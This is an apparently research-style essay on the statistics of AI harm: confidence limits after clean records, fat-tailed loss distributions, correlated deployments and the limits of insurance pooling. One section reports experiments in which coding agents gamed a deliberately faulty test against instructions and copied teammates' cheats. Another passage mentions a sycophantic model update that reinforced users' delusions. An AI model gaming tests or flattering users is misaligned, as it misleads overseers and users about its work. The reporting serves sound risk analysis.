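If no loss can exceed a known ceiling H, expected loss is at most H times the probability of any loss. After n clean deployments, the rule of three limits that probability to about 3/n with 95% confidence, so expected loss is at most about 3H/n. No formula that depends only on the record can give a lower limit at the same confidence level. If the loss were H with a probability slightly below 3/n, a clean record would occur more than 5% of the time, and a formula that gave a lower limit would be wrong whenever it did.

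With a low ceiling, the limit can be very reassuring. Suppose a customer service agent can issue refunds of up to $500 and can cause no other harm. After a million clean deployments, its expected loss is at most $0.0015 per deployment. Claims about catastrophic harm are much harder to support, because a realistic ceiling may be so high that the limit isn't useful. If H is 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, a billion clean deployments show only that the expected loss is at most 24 deaths per deployment. Reducing the limit to one death per million deployments would take 24 quadrillion clean deployments.

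Gaffke's method also gives an upper limit for records that contain some losses. The analyst adds one imaginary loss of size H to the record, instead of a zero, and takes the 95th percentile of the weighted averages. For a record with no losses, the limit is again about 3H/n, and recorded losses can only raise it.

Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared Gaffke's two-sided interval with eight others for outcomes of 0, ½ or 1. At sample sizes of 5, 10 and 30, Gaffke's nominal 95% interval contained the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the comparison. The usual Student's t interval contained it only 6%, 12% and 31% of the time in the worst cases. These are the chances that an outcome with a probability of 1 in 80 appears at least once in the sample. When it doesn't appear, all the observations are the same, so the t interval has zero width and misses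 the true mean. Ming and colleagues proved that in large samples Gaffke's interval is nearly as narrow as the usual normal interval. Both results require the analyst to know the ceiling.

A known limit on the variance, or on a lower moment when the variance is infinite, can replace the ceiling on losses. The median-of-means method divides the n losses into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If the standard deviation of a single loss is σ, Chebyshev's inequality gives each block average at most a 25% chance of being more than 2σ · √(k/n) from the true mean. The median can be that far off only if at least half of the block averages are, and the probability of that falls exponentially as k grows.

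Calculating the median doesn't require knowing σ, but calculating its margin of error does. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) traces the need for a moment limit known in advance directly to Bahadur and Savage. The data can't supply that limit, because Chen's notes extend the impossibility to the variance. In the two-outcome example, even an analyst who knew the true standard deviation could conclude only that expected loss is at most 19.5, using the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. Knowing the standard deviation would also imply that a loss of one billion has a probability of at most about 2 in a billion, so the analyst would already know a great deal about the catastrophe that the record was supposed to rule out.

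*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) studies how much an assumption about the variance can be weakened. It defines an effective sample size, n · s, where s is a share between 0 and 1. The share is close to 1 when observations of moderate size account for most of the variance, and close to 0 when very rare ones do. The best possible interval has a length proportional to σ / √(n · s). The analyst does not need to know σ, but must specify a minimum for s in advance and can't learn it from the data.

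By their definition, 100 million deployments of the two-outcome system have an effective sample size of 0.2, which equals the expected number of catastrophes in the record. At 95% confidence, the share s jumps to 1 at about 1.5 billion deployments, where the chance of a record with no catastrophes falls to 5%. Hammouda and colleagues give insurance portfolios with extremely rare catastrophic claims as a practical example of the difficult case. They also extend the result to infinite variance, where the interval shrinks more slowly and the analyst needs a similar assumption about a lower moment.

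Müller argues that an analyst has to assume something about the tail, and that an approximately Pareto (power-law) tail is a reasonable choice because extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, has worked well empirically. His test applies this theory to the largest and smallest observations, eight of each by default, and uses a normal approximation for the average of the rest. It is designed for samples of at least 50 and needs a finite variance. He proves that when the tail exponent is between 2 and 3, the test's error rate approaches the nominal rate faster than the ordinary t-test's does, while the bootstrap offers no such improvement.

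*Empirical-likelihood-based confidence interval for the mean with a heavy-tailed distribution* (Peng, 2004) gives a method that also covers infinite variance, as long as the tail exponent is above 1. The method fits power laws to the tails and makes no assumption about the shape of the middle of the distribution. Peng simulated 500 samples of 1,000 observations each from a distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5. The normal 95% interval contained the true mean in 78% of samples, compared with 94% for Peng's interval and 95% for the subsample bootstrap.

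This better coverage came with occasional very high upper limits. Peng also applied the method to 2,156 Danish fire losses of more than one million kroner from 1980 to 1990. Earlier analyses had put the exponent for these losses between 1 and 2. The method's interval for the mean usually lay higher than the subsample bootstrap's.

Müller's and Peng's methods assume that losses don't follow the kind of distribution used in the Bahadur–Savage proof. A record of fires or AI incidents can show that a power law fits the losses observed so far, but it can't rule out a larger catastrophe of a different kind. The methods are most persuasive when the same process produces small and large losses, as when a small fire grows into a large one. An analyst may learn little from an AI system's everyday errors about a catastrophe with a different cause.

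A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of p, called a prior, and updates it with the record. This always produces an expected loss if the prior includes a finite expected size for the catastrophe. In the two-outcome example, with a loss of one billion, a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives an average p of about 1/n after n deployments without a catastrophe. After 100 million such deployments, the expected loss is 10 and the expected net value is −9. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice meant to carry little information, gives an expected loss of 5 and an expected net value of −4.

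A more optimistic analyst might use a prior with density proportional to p^(−0.99), which puts half its weight on values of p below 10^(−30). The same record then gives an expected loss of 0.1 and an expected net value of +0.9. The three analysts agree on the benefit, the size of the catastrophe and every recorded deployment, but they disagree on the sign of the expected net value because their priors differ.

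More data would eventually make them converge on the probability, if the size of the loss is known. If the size is also uncertain, and the analyst's beliefs about it are independent of beliefs about p, a clean record doesn't change the beliefs about size. Doubling the prior expected size of a catastrophe then doubles the expected loss after any number of clean deployments.

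## How fat the tail of harm from AI is, and what a ceiling on losses changes

No event can kill more people than are alive or destroy more wealth than exists. Every real loss distribution therefore has a finite mean and variance, even if a fitted power law implies that either is infinite. On this view, the ordinary central limit theorem applies to harm from AI, and an analyst can trust the sample mean once the record is long.

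Statisticians who work with fat tails accept that losses have a ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found that war deaths appear to have an infinite mean, but concluded that the mean must be finite because the dead cannot outnumber the world's population. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, grant that the world's money is finite. They still use infinite-mean models because these often fit loss data better, and they warn that cutting off the tail can give unstable or misleading results. Whether a ceiling makes the sample mean reliable depends on how long a record must be before the ceiling affects it.

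### When a ceiling starts to matter

Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, showed when a ceiling on losses changes the distribution of their total, for tail exponents below 2. In the simplest version of their model, losses follow a power law, but any loss above a ceiling H counts as H. If X is a loss before the ceiling applies, the ceiling reduces on average n · P(X > H) of the losses in a record of n. When that number is close to zero, the ceiling has probably changed nothing in the record. They prove that the total then follows the same stable distribution as it would without a ceiling. When the number is large, the total follows a normal distribution instead.

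For a Pareto distribution in which m is the smallest loss counted, P(X > H) is (m/H)^α, so the change comes when n is around (H/m)^α. If m is one death, H is 8 billion deaths and α is 1.2, the change comes at about 770 billion fatal incidents. *Effect of truncation on large deviations for heavy-tailed random vectors* (2011) finds the same division for the probability of extreme totals. A distant ceiling has a negligible effect, and a near one makes the losses behave as if their tail were thin.

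The table shows the same calculation for other exponents. The last column gives the share of the true mean that comes from events larger than the typical worst event in a record of 10,000 fatal incidents.

| Tail exponent | Fatal incidents needed before the ceiling matters | True mean, in deaths per fatal incident | Share of the mean beyond the typical worst of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 720 trillion | 3.0 | 5% |
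| 1.2 | 770 billion | 5.9 | 21% |
| 1.0 | 8 billion | 24 | 61% |
| 0.7 | 8.6 million | 3,100 | 96% |

At α = 1.2, the ceiling lowers the true mean only from 6 deaths to 5.95. It also makes the standard deviation finite, at about 14,500 deaths, but this does not help estimate the error in the average from a realistic record. For a million incidents, dividing 14,500 by the square root of the number of incidents gives a standard error of 14.5, more than twice the true mean, while the actual error is typically below 1. The standard deviation is so large because of catastrophes that a million incidents would almost certainly not include.

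AI losses therefore do not literally have infinite variance, but the case against relying on sample means does not depend on it. A sample mean is unreliable to the extent that the true mean comes from events too rare to appear in the record. The two-outcome system had this problem even though its variance was finite, and the upper limit of 3H/n is of little use when H is the whole human population.

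When α is below 1, the expected loss would be infinite without a ceiling, so the ceiling largely determines it. At α = 0.7, doubling the ceiling H raises the expected loss by 23%, even though a loss record of any realistic length would look the same.

### Shadow means for deaths in war

A shadow mean is computed from a fitted tail with a ceiling on losses, so it includes the part of the tail nobody has observed yet. Cirillo and Taleb calculated one for war after compiling 565 armed conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They scaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, so a war that killed 1% of humanity in the eighth century counts as 72 million deaths.

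Their method stretches the scale of deaths until the ceiling lies at infinity, because the standard tools for power-law tails assume that there is no ceiling. A toll y becomes

φ(y) = m − H · ln((H − y) / (H − m)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Tolls far below H hardly change: 72 million becomes 72.4 million. Half the world's population, 3.6 billion, becomes 5.0 billion, and 99% of it becomes 33 billion. To the stretched tolls above 145,000, Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than w is

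(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and the tail exponent α is 1/ξ. They estimated ξ at 1.59 with a standard error of 0.13, so α is about 0.63. Reversing the transformation gives a distribution of actual deaths with a maximum of H and a finite mean.

The recorded conflicts above the threshold caused an average of 17.7 million scaled deaths each. The published shadow mean is 36.9 million, 2.08 times that average. With other thresholds, the ratio ranges from 1.85 to 2.88. Raising the ceiling to 9 billion increases the shadow mean to 40.4 million.

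The exponent α is robust to the poor quality of historical death tolls. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, run from 8 million to 36 million deaths. Cirillo and Taleb drew 100,000 new samples from their data with replacement, and the fitted α was 1 or more in fewer than 0.5% of them. Replacing each toll with a random value between the lowest and highest historical estimates also made little difference.

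The shadow mean is less secure. Putting the published parameters into the published formula gives about 31 million deaths (1.7 times the sample mean) instead of 37 million. Moving ξ by one standard error in either direction, with σ held fixed, changes this figure to about 22 million or 42 million. With the published parameters, more than 60% of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill over 19% of humanity, the largest share killed by any war in the data. The estimate therefore depends on one power law holding from recorded wars to near-extinction, which the historical record can't test.

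### The dispute over the long peace

A more optimistic reading of war data is that the underlying risk has fallen. The psychologist Steven Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* argues that violence has declined, measuring wars relative to world population. Large wars have been less frequent since the Second World War, a pattern that scholars call the long peace. If the underlying risk has fallen, a tail fitted to two thousand years of history overstates the present risk.

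In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested whether the long peace could be due to chance. He used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, measured by battle deaths not scaled to population. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths fit a power law with α = 0.53 ± 0.07. (He published 1.53, which is the exponent of the density.) He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003.

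Clauset then simulated histories in which the risk never changes. He kept the dates of the wars and drew each war's size at random from the full record. In 62% of these histories, a period at least as long as the post-war one had no more than five large wars. He estimates that the long peace would have to last about another 100 years to be statistically distinguishable from luck. Cirillo and Taleb make a similar point about larger conflicts, those with at least 5 million deaths. These have occurred 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one is weak evidence of a change in either direction.

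These analyses do not show that Pinker is wrong. Clauset concludes that any change after 1945 can't have been dramatic, but he does not rule out a smaller one. Showing a real decline would require evidence about causes, such as alliances or trade, because we can't tell improvement from luck by the counts alone.

The two sides also disagree about scaling deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this assumes everyone contributes equally to violence, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Cirillo and Taleb argue that the scaling inflates ancient wars and so creates an apparent decline, but their headline ratio of 2.08 uses scaled deaths. With unscaled deaths, they estimate α at 0.67 and the shadow mean at 1.6 to 7.5 times the sample mean.

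### Measured tails for cyberattacks, nuclear accidents and pandemics

Cyber incidents are probably the closest comparison for harm from AI, since both spread through shared software. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to pick out claims with a common cause, and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations and together covered over 5,000 claims. Insurance payouts are a poor measure of economic loss because policies have deductibles and limits, so they measured each event by its number of victims, weighted by year.

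The fitted power law has α = 0.74, so events ten times as large are about 5.5 times rarer. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate from this to estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data will occur about every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. They put the loss from such an event at about $200 billion and consider it manageable for insurers.

Their figures also show why an average would be hard to establish. Dividing the size of each event by its expected interval gives about $0.5 billion a year for events of $2 billion, $0.7 billion for events of $20 billion and $1 billion for events of $200 billion. Larger events contribute more to the expected loss, so the total depends on how large the largest possible event is.

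The model also fits older events poorly. It predicts an event ten times the size of the largest in the sample about every 28 years. If that largest event cost $1 billion, one ten times the size would cost $10 billion, and a separate historical list contains nine of those since 1998. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of those losses occurred before 2005 and that victim counts are only loosely related to costs.

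Chen and Wang collect exponents from earlier studies of other harms. They report values between 0.6 and 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, and a value below 1 for pandemic deaths. Their review gives no sample sizes or standard errors for these values.

| Harm | Data | Tail exponent | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in all armed conflicts (Cirillo and Taleb) | 565 conflicts, AD 1–2015, fitted above 145,000 scaled deaths | 0.63 | Standard error of about 0.05 |
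| Battle deaths in wars between states (Clauset) | 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, 1823–2003 | 0.53 | ± 0.07 |
| Victims of cyber events (Henderson and colleagues) | More than 150 events, 2020–2024 | 0.74 | Roughly 0.70 to 0.85 |
| Cyber losses (Chen and Wang) | Earlier studies | 0.6 to 0.7 | Range only |
| Losses from nuclear accidents (Chen and Wang) | Earlier studies | 0.6 to 0.7 | Range only |
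| Deaths in pandemics (Chen and Wang) | Earlier study | Below 1 | Upper bound only |

All these exponents are below 1, which would imply an infinite mean if there were no ceiling. But Chen and Wang set out to find examples with infinite means, so their list can't show how common such tails are. Some of the evidence behind the list is also weak. One study of banks' operational losses, such as losses from fraud and system failures, estimated exponents from 0.7 to 1.2 for eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but only two were significantly below 1.

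### Why power laws and lognormals are hard to tell apart

The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal curve. Its mean and variance are finite even without a ceiling on losses. Henderson and colleagues compared the two on 10,000 resampled versions of their data. The lognormal fitted slightly better on average, but the difference was far from statistically significant. They continued with the power law because they wanted a worst-case estimate.

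On a log-log graph, the probability of exceeding a given loss is a straight line for a Pareto distribution and a downward curve for a lognormal. If lognormal losses are very spread out, the curve bends so gently that a short stretch of it looks straight. For lognormal losses whose natural logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the probability of exceeding a loss falls between 20 and 400 about as fast as a power law with exponent α = 0.65. The equivalent exponent is 0.94 between 400 and 8,100, and 1.25 between 8,100 and 163,000.

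A sample of 1,000 losses from this distribution would have about 136 in the lowest of these bands, 21 in the next and perhaps one above that. With so few large losses, the bend is hard to see. A power law that matched the lognormal between 20 and 400 would overstate the probability of a loss above 163,000 by a factor of about 15. It would also have an infinite mean, while the true mean is 90.

Even if losses are lognormal, the sample mean is still unreliable. In this example, half of the mean comes from losses above 8,100, and only about one loss in 740 is that large, so a record of a few hundred losses would usually contain none of them. Taleb groups extremely thick tails and true power laws together as "fat tails" because he believes they can't be told apart in practice. The choice between them matters a great deal for estimating the probability of a catastrophe far larger than any on record,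 but less for judging whether a short record without catastrophes is reassuring.

### Evidence on the severity of AI incidents

Trout and colleagues argue, mainly from individual cases, that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, alleging that false statements in its AI search feature had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also point to a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions. They see a sign of the damage misuse could do in Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

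They conclude that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers and insurers make little effort to control the largest risks. This is a forecast based on selected cases, and several of the amounts are allegations or guesses about future settlements.

The largest loss would also tend to rise if incidents became more numerous while the loss distribution stayed the same. The typical largest of n losses grows as n^(1/α), so a 3.77-fold rise in the number of losses, matching the rise in the incident index, would triple the typical worst loss of the year at α = 1.2 and raise it nearly sevenfold at α = 0.7. The increase from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far larger than that, but we can't tell from a few chosen cases how much of it reflects a change in severity.

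Measuring the tail would require a large set of incidents with a loss recorded for each, in money or lives. Public databases mostly lack these figures. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses about 1,500 of these incidents and treats the ratings as ordinal. A rating of 4 is worse than a rating of 2, but it could mean twice the harm or a million times the harm, so the ratings can't be used to estimate a tail exponent.

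Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, built a much larger collection by grouping 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. They labelled each incident by cause, field and level of risk, but not by the amount of loss. The risk levels are also unreliable, because the language model that labelled the full set was right in only 54% of test cases. The power law they report, with an exponent of 2.53, describes the number of news reports per incident, which measures media attention. An incident with 151 reports, the most in the collection, need not have done more harm than one with a single report.

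Insurers' claims do include amounts of money, but they are incomplete. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers may never label a claim under such a policy as an AI loss. Companies also have reputational reasons to keep internal failures private, and payouts stop at the policy limit, so claims don't show the full size of the largest losses.

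### Perrier's model of threshold crossings

Theory could in principle supply what the data lack. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models when a sudden change in an AI system would produce fat-tailed losses. The model is deliberately simple and uses no data. A single quantity u varies at random. It might represent computing resources, the system's degree of autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. While u is below a critical value c, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above c, the system moves to a new state x, and the loss is proportional to x^p.

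In one of the two cases Perrier considers, x is proportional to (u − c)^(−q), so it grows without bound as u approaches c from above. The loss exceeds y only if u falls in a narrow band just above c, whose width is proportional to y^(−1/(pq)). For large y, the probability that u falls in this band is proportional to its width, so the loss has a power-law tail with α = 1/(pq). If q is ½ and p is 2, α is 1 and the mean loss is infinite.

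The fat tail appears in this case even if u varies only within a narrow range. But the assumption behind it is hard to defend for AI, because it implies that a system that barely crosses the threshold does more damage than one that goes far beyond it.

In the other case, x is proportional to (u − c)^q, so damage grows with distance from the threshold. A loss above y then requires u to exceed c by an amount proportional to y^(1/(pq)), so the tail of the loss depends on the tail of u. If the chance that u exceeds a large value t falls as t^(−a), the loss has a tail exponent of a/(pq). If u is bounded or follows a normal distribution, the loss has no power-law tail. Perrier's main example, a fold with q = ½, belongs to this case. A fold is a standard form from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of abrupt change in smoothly varying systems. Crossing a threshold therefore produces a fat tail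 in this model only if the response becomes infinite at the threshold or the cause is already fat-tailed.

### No established exponent for AI harm

No one has established a tail exponent for harm from AI. The public data sets do not record losses in a form that would allow an estimate, and Perrier's model gives an exponent only after someone has chosen its parameters. Analysts disagree about what to do in the meantime. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, would restrict tail measures to cases with a defensible loss distribution and use stress scenarios everywhere else.

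Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes using a distribution from a similar system without AI. For a warehouse robot, an analyst could start from data on ordinary mechanical pickers and add a small probability ε of an extreme failure drawn from a fat-tailed distribution. Experts would choose both ε and the fatness of the tail, and their choices could be corrected using data from later incidents. Until then, the tail is an expert judgement. It has the same form as the contamination that Bahadur and Savage showed a finite record can't rule out.

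Estimating the tail of harm from AI using data on cyberattacks, wars or pandemics is reasonable to the extent that AI causes harm through the same channels. Even a small share of such incidents could determine how fat the tail is, because the kind of incident with the lowest tail exponent eventually becomes the most common as losses get larger. Suppose that 99% of AI incidents have a tail exponent of 2 and 1% have an exponent of 0.7, with the same minimum loss. The second group outnumbers the first among losses more than about 34 times the minimum. An analyst who fitted a single exponent to a record made up mostly of ordinary failures could miss the incidents that account for most of the expected harm.

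## Why deployments of one model are not independent trials

The limit theorems and confidence limits described so far assume that losses are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one deployment doesn't help predict the next. Deployments of one AI model often violate this assumption because every copy has the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and usually the same safeguards, suppliers and attackers. An input that defeats the safeguards in one customer's installation will probably defeat them in the next. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw or event makes many units fail together.

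### Effective sample size

Suppose that every pair among n losses has the same correlation r, which is 0 for independent losses and 1 for losses that rise and fall in exact proportion. If a single loss has variance σ², the total has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ², and the sample mean has variance

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For independent losses it would be σ²/n. The n correlated losses therefore determine the mean only as precisely as

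n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones would. This number is the effective sample size. (Hammouda and colleagues use the same term for a different quantity.) With r at 0.001, a billion uses are worth about 1,000 independent ones. A thousand uses are already worth 500 and a million are worth 999, so additional use soon adds almost nothing. The effective sample size can never exceed 1/r.

In *The Unholy Trinity*, Kousky and Cooke (2009) call such small correlations micro-correlations and show how easy they are to miss. They compared yearly flood insurance claims in pairs of randomly chosen US counties from 1980 to 2006. The average correlation was 0.04, and 91% of the pairs had a correlation too weak to distinguish from zero. When they compared the combined claims of 500 counties with those of another 500, the average correlation was 0.71. Adding up claims cancels the local variation and leaves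 the part that counties share.

They also calculated what an insurer must charge if it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim, and accepts a 0.5% chance of insolvency. The premium must be 1.26 times the expected loss if the claims are independent, 1.85 times if the correlation between claims is 0.001, and 3.58 times if it is 0.01.

The formula for the effective sample size requires a finite variance. If the variance is infinite, the correlation is undefined, and any correlation calculated from data depends heavily on a few extreme losses. Kousky and Cooke suspect that flood claims have infinite variance, so the correlations they calculated from 27 years of claims may not hold in later years.

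### What the average converges to

A more general result requires only finite means. Let Z be a condition that all deployments share, such as whether a model has a particular flaw, and suppose that the losses are independent once Z is fixed. The sample mean then converges to E[L | Z], the expected loss given Z, by the law of large numbers. The overall expected loss E[L] is the average of E[L | Z] over all the conditions that might have held, weighted by their probabilities. We can't estimate the expected losses under the other conditions from even a long record collected under one.

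Suppose people use a model a billion times a year, with a benefit of 1 per use. The model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that is harmless until a shared trigger appears, such as a published input that switches off the safeguards. Each year, the trigger has a 10% chance of appearing, however much people use the model. If the model has the flaw and the trigger appears, one use in 1,000 that year causes a loss of 2 million. Otherwise there are no losses.

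The chance of a catastrophe in the first year is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The average loss per use is about 2,000 in a catastrophic year and zero in any other, so the expected loss is 2 and the expected net value is −1, as in the earlier two-outcome example. But a billion uses now have a 0.1% chance of including at least one catastrophe, compared with 86% in that example, where the uses were independent. The correlation between two uses in the same year is only about 0.001.

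A clean first year lowers the probability of the flaw from 1% to 0.9%, and the expected loss for the following year from 2 to 1.8. It takes seven clean years for the expected loss to fall below the benefit. Increasing deployment to a trillion uses a year would not shorten that time, because each year gives the trigger only one chance to appear. An analyst who assumed independence and applied the rule of three after the first year would conclude, with 95% confidence, that the expected loss was at most 0.006.

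A shared unknown can also produce a fat tail when no single condition has one. Kousky and Cooke describe losses that follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Given a rate λ, the chance of a loss above x is e^(−λx) and the mean is 1/λ. All the losses share the same λ, but the analyst does not know it. If beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution with shape ν and a scale of 1, averaging over them gives

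P(L > x) = (1 + x)^(−ν),

which is a power law with tail exponent ν. If ν is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. Yet any long record would look thin-tailed, and its average would settle near 1/λ. That average is a good guide as long as λ stays the same. If a new model or a new kind of attacker brings a new value of λ, the old record amounts to one observation of λ, even if it contains a billion losses.

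### Evidence that AI deployments can fail together

Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments of the general-purpose models that AI agents run on. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Even if the three had equal shares, two randomly chosen deployments would have the same provider at least 21% of the time. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking behind these agents.

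A change at one provider can reach all its customers at once. In 2025, OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more agreeable but reversed the update a week later, after many users found that it was sycophantic and, for instance, reinforced delusions. Researchers also found a flaw that could expose customer data in every agent built on Agentforce, a Salesforce product. Trout and colleagues compare the risk to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world. They put the US losses at tens of billions of dollars.

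Some causes of loss could affect several providers at once, such as inputs that defeat many models' safeguards, flaws in the common protocols that connect agents to other software, and court rulings that extend liability. A backup from a second provider then helps less than it seems to. If each provider fails on one day in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. If instead one in 20 of each provider's failures affects both, they fail together on about one day in 20,000.

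Trout and colleagues also give reasons for reassurance. Each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and frequent rebuilding removes old flaws. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could affect all models at once, but none has caused a major loss. Market shares therefore show how many deployments could fail together, but not how often that will happen.

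Agents' behaviour can also become statistically dependent when they read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. One test in each problem was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to get around the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents that made the faulty test pass anyway were cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

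Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

One sentence in the instructions also had a large effect. When lone agents read that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

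Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% cheated after three rounds.

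These experiments tracked rule-breaking in programming exercises and did not measure loss. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The cheating also did not spread to the networks' second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

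The experiments nonetheless show how an accurate average can mislead. The 7% rate is a fair estimate of how often agents cheat when working alone. A million more solo trials would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal that the same model cheats 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat.

### Whether pooling still helps

Trout and colleagues claim that diversification "breaks down entirely" when tails are heavy enough, because a single loss can dwarf all the others. An insurer's average loss per policy is a sample mean, as is average harm per deployment, so the claim also bears on any argument that large numbers of deployments make harm predictable.

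Pooling independent losses can increase risk when their mean is infinite. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that when Pareto losses have a tail exponent α of 1 or less, a share in a pool is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum loss.

Two losses with α = 1 and a minimum of 1 show why. Each loss exceeds x with probability 1/x. Their average must reach x if either loss reaches d = 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. At least one does so with probability 2/d − 1/d², which is greater than 1/x for every x above 1. At x = 10, the exact chance of reaching x is 10% for a single loss and 11.5% for the average of two. Pooling makes each member's losses smaller but more frequent, and here the higher frequency outweighs the smaller size.

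The theorem also covers rare catastrophes. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later extensions, including one to independent losses with different Pareto distributions.

Chen and colleagues also proved that if the losses have the same distribution with a finite mean, pooling can't be worse at every level unless all the losses are identical. The pooled share has the same mean as a single loss, so it can't be larger at every level.

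In a pool of n members, a single enormous loss pushes each member's share above x only if the loss exceeds about nx. If the minimum loss is 1, the chance that one of the n losses is that large is about n · (nx)^(−α), which is n^(1−α) times the chance that a single loss exceeds x. The table applies this approximation to a pool of 100 independent losses.

| Tail exponent | Chance of a share above a very high level, relative to a single loss | Size of share exceeded with a given tiny probability, relative to a single loss |
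|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.0 times | 7.2 times |
| 1.0 | About the same | About the same |
| 1.2 | 0.40 times | 0.46 times |
| 1.5 | 0.10 times | 0.22 times |
| 2.0 | 0.01 times | 0.10 times |

Chen and Wang give the same threshold of α = 1 for power-law losses in general. When α is between 1 and 2, pooling still reduces the risk of extreme losses, but more slowly than with thin tails. But pooling can also make moderately bad outcomes more likely, because the average of many losses exceeds the true mean more often than a single loss does.

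If losses had a ceiling, pooling enough independent losses would eventually help. But Ibragimov and Walden (2007) argue in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that a model without a ceiling can be a reasonable approximation when there are few risks relative to the largest possible loss.

Pooling can also fail because insurers decline to take part. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden model insurers with limited liability, who can't lose more than their capital. If catastrophic losses have heavy tails, these insurers may refuse to offer cover or share risks, even when the market has enough capacity to spread the risk fully. The paper describes a possible role for a central agency that coordinates insurers. Many insurers already exclude large-scale failures of AI model providers or set low limits on cover.

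Dependence makes pooling less effective even if everyone takes part. Chen and Wang review results showing that, for some common forms of positive dependence, stronger dependence makes extreme totals more likely when the mean is finite. Suppose α is 1.5 and 5% of extreme losses come from events that hit every member equally. Pooling doesn't reduce those losses. With 10,000 members, the chance that a member's share is extreme is about 6% of the chance that a single loss is, compared with 1% if all losses were independent. A larger pool would lower this ratio, but never below 5%.

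Losses can be nearly unrelated most of the time and still become extreme together, so their ordinary correlation may not reveal this risk. Kousky and Cooke call this pattern tail dependence and find signs of it in Florida's wind and flood claims. Rivers often flood without high winds, but a severe hurricane brings both wind and flooding.

### When models and uses change

Repeated trials must also come from one unchanging distribution. If expected loss changes over time, the sample mean estimates a weighted average of past expected losses, which may differ from next year's expected loss. Trout and colleagues argue that actuarial models will therefore lag behind AI agents. They cite estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, a rate that would multiply it by 64 in two years.

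Rapid growth in use partly offsets the problem because recent years count for more in the average. On Trout and colleagues' usage index, 2025 accounts for 78% of all use from 2023 to 2025. But suppose expected loss per use doubles every year, from 1 in 2023 to 8 in 2026. The use-weighted average for 2023 to 2025 would be 3.5, less than half the expected loss in 2026. Using only the 2025 data would raise the estimate to just 4 and leave a shorter record.

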